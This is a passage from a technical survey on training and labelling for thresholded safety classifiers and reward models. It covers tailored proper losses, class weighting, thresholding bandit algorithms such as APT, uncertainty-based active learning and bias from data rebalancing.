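where the integral runs over the thresholds between $p$ and $\hat p$. Each of those thresholds contributes its distance from $p$, which is the regret from a flipped decision there, and all other thresholds contribute nothing. Squared error and log loss therefore both average the regret over many thresholds. They differ only in the weights.

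### Putting the weight near one threshold

Buja and colleagues use "tailoring" to mean choosing weights that peak at the threshold in use. Their main tool is the Beta family, $w(t)\propto t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}$. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, the weights centre on $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and larger values make the peak narrower. Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ gives squared error, and $\alpha=\beta=0$ gives log loss. The table compares both with a loss centred on 0.25 ($\alpha=5$, $\beta=15$). Each column's overall scale is arbitrary, so values can only be compared within a column.

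| Threshold | Squared error | Log loss | Loss centred on 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 21.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 21.1 | nearly 0 |

Log loss (cross-entropy) gives a threshold of 0.05 about five times as much weight as one of 0.5. Training a strict filter with it therefore already puts extra weight near the filter's threshold, though thresholds near 0.95 get just as much. Buja and colleagues warn that weighting both ends heavily can lead a simple model to classify poorly at both.

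Tailoring the loss stops working when all the weight is on one threshold. The loss then just adds up the costs of wrong decisions, and a slight change to a score usually changes no decision, so the loss gives no direction in which to adjust the model. Spreading the weight over a band of thresholds helps only inside the band. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that such a loss is proper but not strictly proper. With a band from 0.2 to 0.3 and a true probability of 0.05, every estimate from 0 to 0.2 has the same expected loss.

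A smooth peak has nearly the same problem. Networks usually produce a log-odds score $z$, with $\hat p=\sigma(z)$, and each example pushes that score in proportion to

$$(\hat p-y)\;w(\hat p)\;\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

For log loss the last two factors cancel, leaving $\hat p-y$. A harmless output with a score of 0.95 therefore gets a downward push of 0.95. Under the loss centred on 0.25, the push is practically zero, so training would never correct this false reject. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) avoids this by requiring a minimum weight at every threshold. With a minimum of 1, the push is 0.045, which is enough to move the score eventually but 21 times weaker than under log loss.

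Sharma points out that multiplying the ordinary loss by a number that is larger when the score is near the threshold generally doesn't produce a proper scoring rule. Suppose the number is 4 for scores within 0.1 of a threshold of 0.25 and 1 elsewhere, and the true probability is exactly 0.25. The correct estimate has an expected weighted log loss of 2.25, while a wrong estimate of 0.36 has a loss of only 0.59. Training would push scores out of the region where the developer wanted accuracy.

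The remedy is to treat the multiplier as a constant when computing each update. The push is then the multiplier times $\hat p-y$, which averages to zero only when $\hat p$ equals the true probability. Hand and Vinciotti used a similar method for logistic regression in 2003, giving more weight at each step to examples with estimates near the threshold. Buja and colleagues show that Hand and Vinciotti's method is equivalent to minimising a proper scoring rule with a peak at the threshold.

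None of this applies directly to a Bradley-Terry reward model, which is trained with log loss on the probability that one response beats another. The thresholds in that loss are on this probability, not on the quality of a single response, so a developer would first need scores with a fixed zero point.

### Class weighting moves the threshold

Class weighting multiplies the loss on every harmful example by $w_1$ and the loss on every harmless one by $w_0$, whatever their scores. The output with the lowest expected loss is then no longer $p$ but

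$$\frac{w_1p}{w_1p+w_0(1-p)}.$$

The output of a filter trained with class weights is at least 0.5 when the true probability of harm, $p$, is at least $w_0/(w_0+w_1)$. With weights of 1.9 for harmful examples and 0.1 for harmless ones, a filter that blocks at an output of 0.5 blocks at a true probability of 0.05. A filter trained with equal weights makes the same decisions if it blocks at an output of 0.05. A developer who used both the class weights and the 0.05 threshold would apply the weighting twice and block anything with a probability of harm above about 0.003.

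Class weighting also changes which thresholds matter in training, but it does not create a peak. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives a formula that shows the effect. After converting the outputs back to true probabilities, the weight on threshold $t$ is that of log loss multiplied by

$$\frac{w_0w_1}{w_0(1-t)+w_1t}.$$

With weights of 1.9 and 0.1, the multiplier falls steadily from 1.9 at $t=0$ to 1 at the effective threshold, $t=0.05$, then to 0.19 at $t=0.5$ and 0.1 at $t=1$. Any two class weights that average 1 give a multiplier of exactly 1 at their effective threshold. Compared with plain log loss, the weights in this example therefore leave the emphasis at the threshold unchanged, add some below it and remove a lot above it.

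### A straight line fitted to a curve

To see when threshold weighting helps, suppose each output has a feature $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its true probability of harm is $x^2$. The model can only fit a straight line to this probability. With unlimited data, the line with the lowest mean squared error is $x-\tfrac16$.

If the threshold is 0.25, the filter should block outputs with $x$ above 0.5. The even fit reaches 0.25 at $x=0.417$, so it wrongly blocks every output between 0.417 and 0.5, about 8% of the total. Fitting the line only to outputs very close to the threshold gives $x-0.25$, which touches the curve at $x=0.5$ and makes every decision correctly. Its mean squared error is $1/80$, which is 2.25 times the even fit's $1/180$.

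If the developer later moves the threshold to 0.64, the filter should block outputs above $x=0.8$. The even fit crosses the new threshold at 0.807, and the other line crosses it at 0.89. The table gives the regret per 10,000 outputs when the penalties for the two kinds of mistake add to 1.

| Threshold | Correct crossing | Even fit crosses at | Regret | Fit near 0.25 crosses at | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
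| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.417 | 33 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.807 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 67 |

Because the outcomes are uncertain, perfect decisions at the threshold of 0.25 would still produce a loss of 833 per 10,000 outputs, and the even fit adds only 4% to that. The outputs it wrongly blocks all lie fairly close to the threshold, where a wrong decision adds little loss. When the threshold moves, the line built for 0.25 loses twice as much as it gained at 0.25.

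Labels are also limited in practice, and a fit near the threshold uses only some of them. Suppose the developer fits the second line only to outputs with $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the data. With 1,000 labels, this local fit is typically off by about 0.03 at $x=0.5$, and almost all of that error is due to chance. The even fit is off by about 0.08 there, mostly because a straight line is the wrong shape. With 100 labels, the local fit uses only about 20 of them and is typically off by 0.10 at $x=0.5$, slightly worse than the even fit's 0.09.

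If the model could also use $x^2$, the even fit would have the right shape everywhere and could learn from all the labels. Fitting only near the threshold would then discard four-fifths of the data with no benefit.

### Whether the model can represent the truth

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove results about a general version of this contrast. They compare two ways of using data to make a decision, such as how much stock to order. One fits a model by maximum likelihood, which for yes-or-no outcomes means minimising log loss, and then picks the best decision under that model. The other chooses the model whose decisions would have worked out best on the data.

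If the model class contains the truth and there is enough data, estimating first is better. For any given amount of regret, the estimate-first method is no more likely than the alternative to exceed it. This is because regret depends on the square of the errors in the model's parameters when those errors are small, and no standard method has smaller parameter errors than maximum likelihood under these conditions. If the model class doesn't contain the truth, the order reverses.

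Their proofs assume an objective that varies smoothly with the decision, whereas a filter's decision jumps from accept to reject. But a filter's average regret also usually grows with the square of its errors, so the same reasoning probably applies.

Sharma's experiment comes closest to testing it for threshold weighting. Each simulated case had two features, and the model's log-odds were a weighted sum of them. In one setting the true log-odds had the same form. In the other, Sharma added a sine wave and a product of the features, which the model couldn't represent. The thresholds came from three broad distributions centred on 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the score was the average regret under whichever distribution was worst for the model.

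| Training loss | Regret when the model fits ($\times 10^{-3}$) | Regret when it doesn't ($\times 10^{-3}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.27 | 17.70 |
| Squared error | 0.32 | 16.97 |
| Weights from the average threshold distribution | 0.32 | 16.96 |
| Weights that minimise a worst-case bound | 0.30 | 16.98 |

Log loss had the lowest average regret when the model had the right form, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When the model had the wrong form, both threshold-weighted losses beat log loss by about 4%, but so did squared error, which weights every threshold equally. The threshold distributions were broad and together covered most of the range, so the experiment provides little evidence about a narrow peak around one fixed threshold. The choice of loss mattered far less than the choice of model, since regret was about 60 times as high when the model lacked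 the extra terms.

Buja and colleagues tested losses with narrow peaks on a recreation of an artificial example from Hand and Vinciotti, in which the true probability rises like a spiral staircase. The correct boundary is a straight line at every threshold, but its angle changes with the threshold. With 4,000 simulated points, logistic regression drew its boundary for a threshold of 0.3 almost parallel to the one for 0.5. A loss with its peak at 0.3 put the boundary close to the right place.

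They then used medical records of 724 people to predict diabetes. They split the records at random 400 times. On 200 of the splits they trained a standard logistic regression, and on the other 200 they trained a tailored version with its weights centred on 0.9. The tailored version had clearly lower costs at a threshold of 0.95, a borderline advantage at 0.9, and slightly worse results at 0.5. All 400 splits reuse the same people, so the result is less certain for new patients than for this dataset.

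Both examples used linear models, and Buja and colleagues expect more flexible models to gain less. Tailoring also makes training harder. With the usual conversion from log-odds to probability, log loss is convex for a linear model, so any minimum that training finds is the best one. Losses in the Beta family are no longer convex when $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is above zero, so Sharma started each fit from three different points.

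The case for even training seems stronger for large neural networks, which can in principle represent almost any relationship, though with limited data and training time they may still fit poorly near the threshold. Threshold weighting is more likely to help small probes, such as those that screen prompts for Gemini, because they have less capacity. If a probe isn't accurate enough near the threshold, though, the developer should first try a larger probe or better features, since that would also improve decisions at other thresholds.

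### Class weights on X-rays and photographs

The best evidence from neural networks concerns class weights. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained deep networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and vision transformers to classify small photographs from the CIFAR datasets. In most tests they chose one class, such as pneumonia, and gave errors on its examples 99 times the weight of errors on any other class.

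They compared two methods. The first trained the network with these class weights. The second trained it with plain cross-entropy, then multiplied each predicted probability by its class weight and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If a network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.02 and there is only one alternative, this raises it to 0.67. They judged both methods by the weighted loss, which the first method minimises in training, and by the weighted value of the resulting classifications. The table shows averages over five runs.

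| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, class-weighted training | Weighted loss, even training | Reduction in loss | Gain in classification value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

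Training evenly gave the lower loss every time. The decisions improved less, because many improvements in a probability don't change the classification. For cats, a 27% lower loss raised the value of the classifications only from 0.988 to 0.989. Autor and colleagues used the test images to pick the best point in each training run, which inflates both methods' results but shouldn't favour either.

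With its raw probabilities left unadjusted, the evenly trained network did much worse than the class-weighted one on the weighted measures. So the experiment supports even training only for developers who then set the threshold according to how much each kind of error matters to them.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating what a network learns from how it chooses. Class weights lead it to the right choices but reduce the benefit of learning. When errors on pneumonia are weighted 99 times as heavily as errors on the other class, a high output for pneumonia is nearly always the safe answer, and telling a 30% case from a 60% case hardly lowers the loss. Gans's formula gives a sense of the size of this effect: with class weights of 1.98 and 0.02, the emphasis on a threshold of 0.5 is about 4% of what it is under plain log loss.

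Autor and colleagues weighted the loss by class, not by closeness to a threshold, and they note that their method differs from the one Buja and colleagues describe. Their results therefore don't show that threshold weighting fails, but they do give a reason for caution. With two classes and a cost ratio of 99 to 1, the threshold is 0.01, so the difference between a 30% case and a 60% case doesn't affect any decision. If only accuracy near the threshold mattered, a loss that neglected this difference would do no harm. Yet the networks that learned the difference made equally good or better decisions on average. One plausible reason is that a network uses the same internal features for clear and unclear cases, so it needs training on both. Threshold weighting may have the same problem, because it also puts less emphasis on cases far from the threshold.

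Earlier work on simpler models found less of a difference. According to Autor and colleagues, Elkan suspected in 2001 that including costs in training would have little effect compared with including them in the decision. Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded from a 2022 comparison that whether the decision takes costs into account matters more than the stage at which they are introduced.

*Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* also weights errors after training, but it weights a different kind of error. It recalibrates probabilities so that underestimating a risk counts for more than overestimating it. With a ratio of 5 to 1, the penalty for estimating a patient's risk at 70% is five times as large if the true risk is 80% as it is if the true risk is 60%. This suits people who read the probability itself. Using these probabilities in a filter whose threshold already reflects the relative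 harm of each error would count that harm twice.

### Conditions for keeping costs out of training

Gans, an economist, asks when training evenly is at least as good as weighting the loss for every possible decision, however serious each kind of mistake is. In his model, training can produce estimates that are bunched together or widely spread. Widely spread estimates separate risky outputs from safe ones, but limits on data, model size and training time make them harder to obtain.

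Suppose half of all outputs have a 0.1 probability of harm and half have 0.3, and the threshold is 0.25. A well-trained filter separates the two groups and blocks the second. A filter that learned less might partly mix them, so that the outputs it scores low have a 0.16 probability of harm and the outputs it scores high have 0.24. Both are below the threshold, so this filter does best by blocking nothing. If the penalty is 3 for a false accept and 1 for a false reject, the average penalty per output rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Changing the threshold afterwards cannot recover the lost separation.

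Gans proves that building costs into the loss leads to this kind of blurring under two conditions. The loss with costs must reward extra spread less than the standard loss does at every probability, and either its estimates or those from even training must be a blurred version of the other. Blurring can't improve any decision, so even training is then at least as good for every threshold.

In terms of the weights inside a loss, the first condition requires the loss with costs to have no more weight than the standard loss at any threshold. Class-weighted log loss meets this condition only if neither class weight exceeds 1. Class weights of 1.9 and 0.1 fail because they increase the loss's weight at thresholds below 0.05. Any unequal class weights that average 1 also fail, and that is the scale Autor and colleagues used for the CIFAR photographs. The theorem therefore offers an explanation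 for their findings but doesn't strictly cover them.

Threshold weighting almost inevitably fails the condition because its purpose is to add weight somewhere. A developer could meet the condition by shrinking the whole loss, but that would give up the extra emphasis. Gans's theorem therefore leaves open whether a developer with one permanent threshold should train evenly. His argument is much stronger when thresholds change. A company that sells a filter to customers with their own settings, or expects its safety policy to tighten, would need to retrain a threshold-weighted model each time the threshold changed, but could just move the threshold on an evenly trained one. For both safety classifiers and models that score whether a response is acceptable, Gans recommends training the model to estimate the probability, then setting the rule for showing, refusing or regenerating the response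 according to how bad each kind of error is.

However, he says building the costs into training is better when the effort saved by a simpler signal is worth more than the lost information. People may find detailed probabilities tiring to use, and he cites a study in which radiologists often overrode an AI system's accurate estimates with worse judgements of their own. Human reviewers might have this problem, but a program that compares a score with a threshold doesn't. Even for human reviewers, a developer could train evenly and then show each score as "low", "medium" or "high".

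### Weights that fade during training

Any method that weights examples has another problem when the network is large enough to fit all its training labels. Suppose a filter has one harmful training example at $x=1$, with a weight of 10, and one harmless example at $x=-1$, with a weight of 1. Its log-odds of harm are $ax+b$. Because the filter can classify both examples correctly, increasing $a$ always lowers the loss.

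For each value of $a$, the best $b$ sets the point where the filter switches from harmless to harmful. At $a=2$, that point is $x=-0.67$, close to the harmless example, as the weighting was meant to ensure. At $a=5$ it is $-0.23$, and at $a=20$ it is $-0.06$, almost halfway between the two examples. A weight of 10 gives the harmful example an advantage of about $\log 10$, or 2.3, in log-odds. As $a$ increases, the scores grow but this advantage doesn't, so it shifts the boundary less.

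Byrd and Lipton found this pattern in deep networks in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). Weights changed the classifier early in training, but their effect shrank as training went on. Penalising large parameters restored some of that effect, because the penalty stops the scores from growing without limit. Stopping training early should help for the same reason.

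Weights based on closeness to a threshold can disappear even faster. Each output with a 25% chance of harm is labelled either harmful or harmless, and a network that memorises those labels will score it near 1 or near 0. Few training examples then score near the threshold, so few get extra weight, even though new outputs of the same kind are as uncertain as before. A developer can avoid this by taking the weights from a model that didn't train on those examples, or by labelling more borderline examples instead of weighting existing ones.

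Fading matters more when training lasts longer. In the pneumonia experiment, training evenly did better at every stage, so the class weights were still having a harmful effect. Developers often train reward models for a single pass over the data, which leaves little time for memorising labels. Fading is a greater risk for a filter trained with many passes over a small set of borderline prompts.

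## Choosing which examples to label

A developer can choose which outputs to label next instead of reweighting examples that already have labels. Labels are expensive, especially when they need a doctor or a security expert. A developer who wants the most accuracy near the threshold would label the outputs that score close to it, but these also take the most labels to get right.

### Why close cases need so many labels

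Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, study a simple version of this choice. A learner must identify which items in a set have true values above a threshold. It can take a fixed number of noisy measurements, choosing which item to measure each time. The paper compares this problem to an exam with a pass mark, and the more familiar problem of finding the best few items to a contest.

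For a safety filter, an item could be one prompt that many people label, and its true value would be the share of people who call it harmful. An item could also be a narrow band of scores. Each label would then come from a new prompt in the band, and the true value would be the share of prompts in the band that are harmful.

The average of $n$ labels typically misses the true share by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent measurements between 0 and 1, gives a 95% confidence interval that extends at most $1.36/\sqrt n$ to either side of the average. To put an item on the right side of the threshold, this distance has to be smaller than the item's own distance $d$ from the threshold, so

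$$n > \frac{1.84}{d^2}.$$

An item 0.3 from the threshold needs 21 labels, and one 0.05 away needs 738. Real labels are often less noisy than the inequality allows for, so fewer may be enough.

The algorithm that Locatelli and colleagues propose, APT, labels every item once and then calculates an index for each:

$$\sqrt{n_i}\,\big(|m_i-\tau|+\varepsilon\big).$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of labels item $i$ has so far, $m_i$ is their average, $\tau$ is the threshold and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance the developer chooses. APT labels the item with the lowest index, updates that index and repeats until the budget runs out. It then accepts every item whose average is at least $\tau$.

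Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the tolerance is zero. An item with 16 labels and an average of 0.8 has an index of 1.2, while one with 100 labels and an average of 0.55 has an index of 0.5. APT labels the second item next, even though it already has about six times as many labels. Over time the indexes even out, so the number of labels an item gets is roughly proportional to $1/d^2$.

Locatelli and colleagues prove that the chance of making any mistake falls exponentially with $T/H$, where $T$ is the budget and $H$ is the sum of $1/(d_i+\varepsilon)^2$ over all items. For large budgets, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the exponent. In simulations with ten items and 500 labels, the only methods that beat APT were given $H$ in advance.

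### When to give up on a close case

APT is designed to avoid any mistake outside the tolerance, which is hard when one item is nearly impossible to settle. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) instead minimises the expected number of wrong decisions. Its example is a crowd of workers labelling many tasks, a few of them so ambiguous that the crowd splits almost evenly. A good plan is to give up on those tasks and get the others right.

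An example with two items, at 0.8 and 0.55, and 100 labels shows the difference. Dividing the labels in proportion to $1/d^2$ gives the first item 3 and the second 97, and a majority vote is then wrong 10% of the time on the first and 16% on the second. Giving them 23 and 77 labels instead changes the error rates to below 0.1% and 19%, which reduces the expected number of wrong decisions from 0.27 to 0.19. The algorithm of Tao and colleagues makes a similar adjustment by adding half the logarithm of $n_i$ to an index like APT's, which lowers an item's priority as it receives more labels.

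Both approaches treat all wrong decisions outside the tolerance as equally bad, although those close to the threshold add little regret. Cheshire, Menard and Carpentier (2020), in *The Influence of Shape Constraints on the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, instead measure the loss by how far the worst misplaced item is from the threshold. They prove that, under this measure, giving every item the same number of labels is within a constant factor of the best possible plan in the worst case. Items near the threshold are harder to place, but misplacing them matters less, and the two effects offset each other. For a particular set of items, an adaptive plan can still do better.

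The result changes if the developer knows the order of the items. If the share of harmful prompts rises steadily with the score, a single threshold separates the bands to allow from the bands to block, and the developer can use binary search to look for it. The algorithm of Cheshire and colleagues labels some prompts from the lowest, middle and highest bands of a range, then moves to whichever half appears to contain the threshold. If the threshold seems to lie outside the current range, an earlier step was probably wrong, so the algorithm goes back. For the same guaranteed loss, this reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about the number of bands. The algorithm finds only the threshold and does not improve the order.

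A stopping rule also follows from the regret formula. If each mistake counts as 1, a wrong decision at distance $d$ adds $2d$ expected mistakes, so a developer who can tolerate 0.2 can ignore errors within 0.1 of the threshold. In general, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the regret the developer will accept, divided by the combined cost $\Delta$ of a false accept and a false reject. Labelling of an item can stop once its whole confidence interval lies above $\tau-\varepsilon$ or below $\tau+\varepsilon$. With the interval from Hoeffding's inequality, this happens when

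$$\sqrt{n}\,\big(|m-\tau|+\varepsilon\big) \ge 1.36.$$

The left side is APT's index. The table gives the number of labels needed when the average equals the true value.

| Distance from the threshold | Labels with no tolerance | Labels with a tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 185 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 82 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 153 |
| 0 | no limit | 185 |

A developer who checks the rule after every label gets many chances to stop because of a lucky streak. It is safer to check at a few sample sizes fixed in advance and to divide the 5% error allowance among those checks.

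The right tolerance depends on how often the decision will be used. Suppose the decision would otherwise be a coin toss. Labelling an item at distance $d$ then saves about $\Delta d/2$ each time the decision is used, and takes about $1.84/d^2$ labels. If a label costs $c$ and the decision applies to $M$ outputs, labelling is worthwhile when

$$d > \left(\frac{3.7\,c}{M\Delta}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If a label costs a thousandth as much as a mistake and $\Delta=2$, the tolerance is about 0.12 for a single prompt but 0.012 for a score band that will cover 1,000 future prompts. Paying 738 people to judge one prompt would be a waste, but 738 labels could be worthwhile for a score band that many future prompts will fall into.

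### Disagreement that more labels do not remove

A score near the threshold can mean that the model has seen too few similar examples, or that people disagree about the output. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses the standard terms, epistemic uncertainty for the model's lack of knowledge and aleatoric uncertainty for randomness in the labels. More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty but can't remove aleatoric uncertainty, though they can help estimate it more precisely.

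One way to tell them apart is to train several models on the same problem and compare their estimates. If ten models all give one output a 0.5 chance of being harmful, and for another output five give 0.1 and five give 0.9, the average is 0.5 for both. A rule that picks uncertain scores would therefore rank the two outputs equally. But a label for the second output would show which five models are more likely to be right, which a label for the first can't do because all ten gave the same estimate. The standard measure of this disagreement is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. It is zero for the first output and 0.53 bits for the second.

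This measure doesn't depend on the accept threshold. Suppose a filter blocks outputs whose estimated probability of harm is at least 0.05. An output with estimates ranging from 0.3 to 0.9 across the models has high epistemic uncertainty, yet every model would block it. An output with estimates from 0.01 to 0.15 is a better choice to label, because some models would block it and others would accept it. Another common method, choosing the outputs with the highest entropy, is even worse for this filter, because entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5, far above the threshold.

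Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty can also fail in practice. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) tested them on text labelled for emotions. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty was higher for emotions on which annotators disagreed more, as it should be. But the model's accuracy collapsed when it chose which examples to label by epistemic uncertainty, while choosing by entropy or at random gave stable results. The paper attributes the collapse to choosing examples concentrated on rare emotions. Each method was run only three times, but a filter could plausibly fail in the same way, because a batch of the most uncertain prompts may consist of near-copies of the same odd request.

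Where labellers disagree, a majority vote discards information needed for the threshold. If six out of ten labellers prefer one response, training on the majority label pushes that response's predicted chance of winning towards 1, while training on a target of 0.6 puts its score only 0.41 above the other's. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds such soft targets from four public datasets with several labels per comparison, and compares reward models trained on these targets with ones trained on majority votes.

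Collecting ten labels for every output is rarely affordable, but collecting ten for each output in a small sample near the threshold will at least show how much people disagree there. If they disagree because the instructions are unclear, rewriting the instructions will help more than buying more labels.

### Experiments on choosing preference pairs

Most experiments on choosing which examples to label for reward models use pairs of responses, and their results conflict. The clearest support for labelling close cases comes from Zhao and Jun's *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026). Their threshold is a reward difference of zero, where the preferred response changes. They calculate a confidence interval for each pair's reward difference. Among the pairs whose interval includes zero, they label the one whose nearer endpoint is furthest from zero. A pair gets no more labels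 once its interval excludes zero, even if the size of the difference is still very uncertain.

They prove that this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 99 out of 100 unrelated pairs have a reward difference of 1 and the last has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a method that uses only the width of the intervals needs about 10,000 labels to get every preference right, while their method needs about 200.

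They tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless responses. The reward model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model, and it received labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted held-out preferences more accurately with this method than with five alternatives, including random choice. Picking the pairs with the smallest estimated difference improved accuracy slowly at first but caught up later. The reward model trained with the method also selected better responses in best-of-8, as measured by two larger reward models, though some confidence intervals included zero.

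*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a reward model estimated their quality and its own uncertainty, and a selection rule picked two for a language-model judge to compare. The team used the resulting pairs to train a new reward model and to fine-tune a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the untrained model, on RewardBench 2 for the reward model and averaged over four benchmarks for the language model.

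| Pair chosen for labelling | Reward model | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two responses that both look strong | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues count differences of at least 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for language models as significant. Choosing the most uncertain comparison was therefore not clearly better than choosing at random for the reward model, and it was worse for the language model. Choosing pairs with a large gap was the best of these four methods for both models. The team explains that such pairs give less noisy labels than pairs of similarly strong answers.

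A simple calculation supports them. Suppose two responses differ only in accuracy, by an amount $z$, and the reward model has to learn how much weight $\theta$ to give accuracy. If the better response wins with probability $p$, the information one label provides about $\theta$ is proportional to $z^2p(1-p)$. Identical responses provide none. The information is highest when the scores differ by about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Close pairs matter most to Zhao and Jun because they want to get every preference in a fixed set right, even the ones that hardly affect quality.

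Training on difficult pairs can even make a model worse. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by training models on half the data and calculating their loss on the other half. They trained four language models with DPO on two datasets. Including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on the larger dataset, and training only on the easier pairs gave win rates 9–16% higher than standard DPO. Label errors don't seem to be the main reason, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

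These difficult pairs differ from close ones. A pair's loss is higher than that of a tie when the model scores the response the labeller rejected above the one they chose. The hardest pairs in Gao and colleagues' ranking are therefore those where other models score the rejected response higher by a wide margin. Their results are a reason not to choose examples by high loss, but they are weaker evidence about examples that score near a threshold.

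Active selection can also fail to beat random choice. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters by DPO on pairs of their own responses, labelled during training. Their selection method chose the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. It did not consistently improve win rate, and it made each cycle of labelling and training take 20 times as long. It did help one model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes collapsed under random selection. With one judge, that model lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks when trained on random pairs and none when trained on selected pairs.

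*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes a faster way to estimate uncertainty. The method trains one network instead of several, tracks its uncertainty within a small subspace of its parameters, and chooses the comparisons with the highest expected information. On control tasks, it used labels at least as efficiently as four common alternatives and ran much faster. Faster selection would address the objection about time, but not the finding that selected pairs were no better than random ones.

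None of these experiments measured decisions at an accept threshold, and the responses in a close pair may both be far from it. To improve accept decisions, a developer needs to choose individual responses by their distance from the threshold and label each one as acceptable or unacceptable. Experiments on safety classifiers, covered in the next section, come closer to this.

A developer can also use a costly judge to make decisions directly rather than to label training data. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) does this during reinforcement learning by having a stronger language model compare the pairs the reward model is unsure about. The paper describes adding these verdicts to the reward model's training data as a natural next step.

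### How the choice of examples biases the scores

Labelling more outputs near the threshold changes the mix of training examples, but it doesn't change the chance that an output with a given score is acceptable. If 60% of the outputs in a score band are acceptable, about 60% of the labels in that band will be "acceptable" whether the developer labels one output in ten or all of them. A model that can represent the true probabilities will therefore still learn them, while one that is too simple will fit better near the threshold and worse elsewhere, as the straight line fitted to a curve did in the last section.

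Choosing examples by their labels is different. Suppose labellers reject 20% of outputs, and the developer adds or repeats rejected examples until they make up 40% of the data. Each rejection is now twice as common as before, and each acceptance is 0.75 times as common, so the odds of acceptance at every score fall to 0.375 times their true value. Rho and Lee, whose reward model includes an option to reject every response, give the general formula, based on work by Manski and Lerman in 1977. If $Q$ is a share in the original data and $H$ the same share after rebalancing, the log-odds of acceptance change by

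$$\log\frac{H_{\text{accept}}}{Q_{\text{accept}}} - \log\frac{H_{\text{reject}}}{Q_{\text{reject}}} = \log\frac{0.6}{0.8} - \log\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx -0.98.$$

An output with a true 50% chance of being acceptable now gets an estimate of 27%. A threshold meant to accept anything above 50% would accept only outputs with a true chance above 73%.

For this reason, Rho and Lee advise against any rebalancing. Rebalancing can still be useful when one label is very rare, if the developer knows the original shares and corrects for the change. The developer can either add 0.98 to every log-odds score or, in training, weight each rejection by $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$ and each acceptance by $0.8/0.6 \approx 1.33$. Weighting reproduces the original fit even when the model has the wrong form, but it usually makes the estimates noisier.

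Some data are chosen by outcome even though they appear to be chosen by content. Harmful replies that users report, and prompts that got past a filter in testing, enter the dataset because the filter made a mistake. Nobody knows how many similar mistakes went unreported, so the formula can't correct for them. These examples can still teach the model useful features, but the developer should use a separate random sample to calibrate the scores and set the threshold.

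Even choosing examples by score distorts any average over the labelled sample. Suppose a filter handles 10,000 outputs. The developer labels half of the 1,000 nearest the threshold and finds 150 wrong decisions, then labels 1% of the other 9,000 and finds one. Wrong decisions make up 26% of the labelled outputs, but the filter's estimated error rate is 4%. Each label near the threshold represents 2 outputs and each of the others represents 100, which gives an estimated 300 wrong decisions near the threshold and 100 elsewhere. The estimate of 100 is based on a single wrong decision, so the true number away from the threshold could easily be anywhere from about 3 to 540.

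Adaptive selection also makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, because each new example is chosen based on the labels so far. Zhao and Jun solve this in the version of their method with a guarantee by relabeling all the chosen pairs at the end and fitting the final model only to the new labels. This is expensive, and a smaller random sample is usually enough to check a model.

### A labelling procedure

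For a filter or reward model with a fixed rule for accepting outputs, these results suggest working in rounds.

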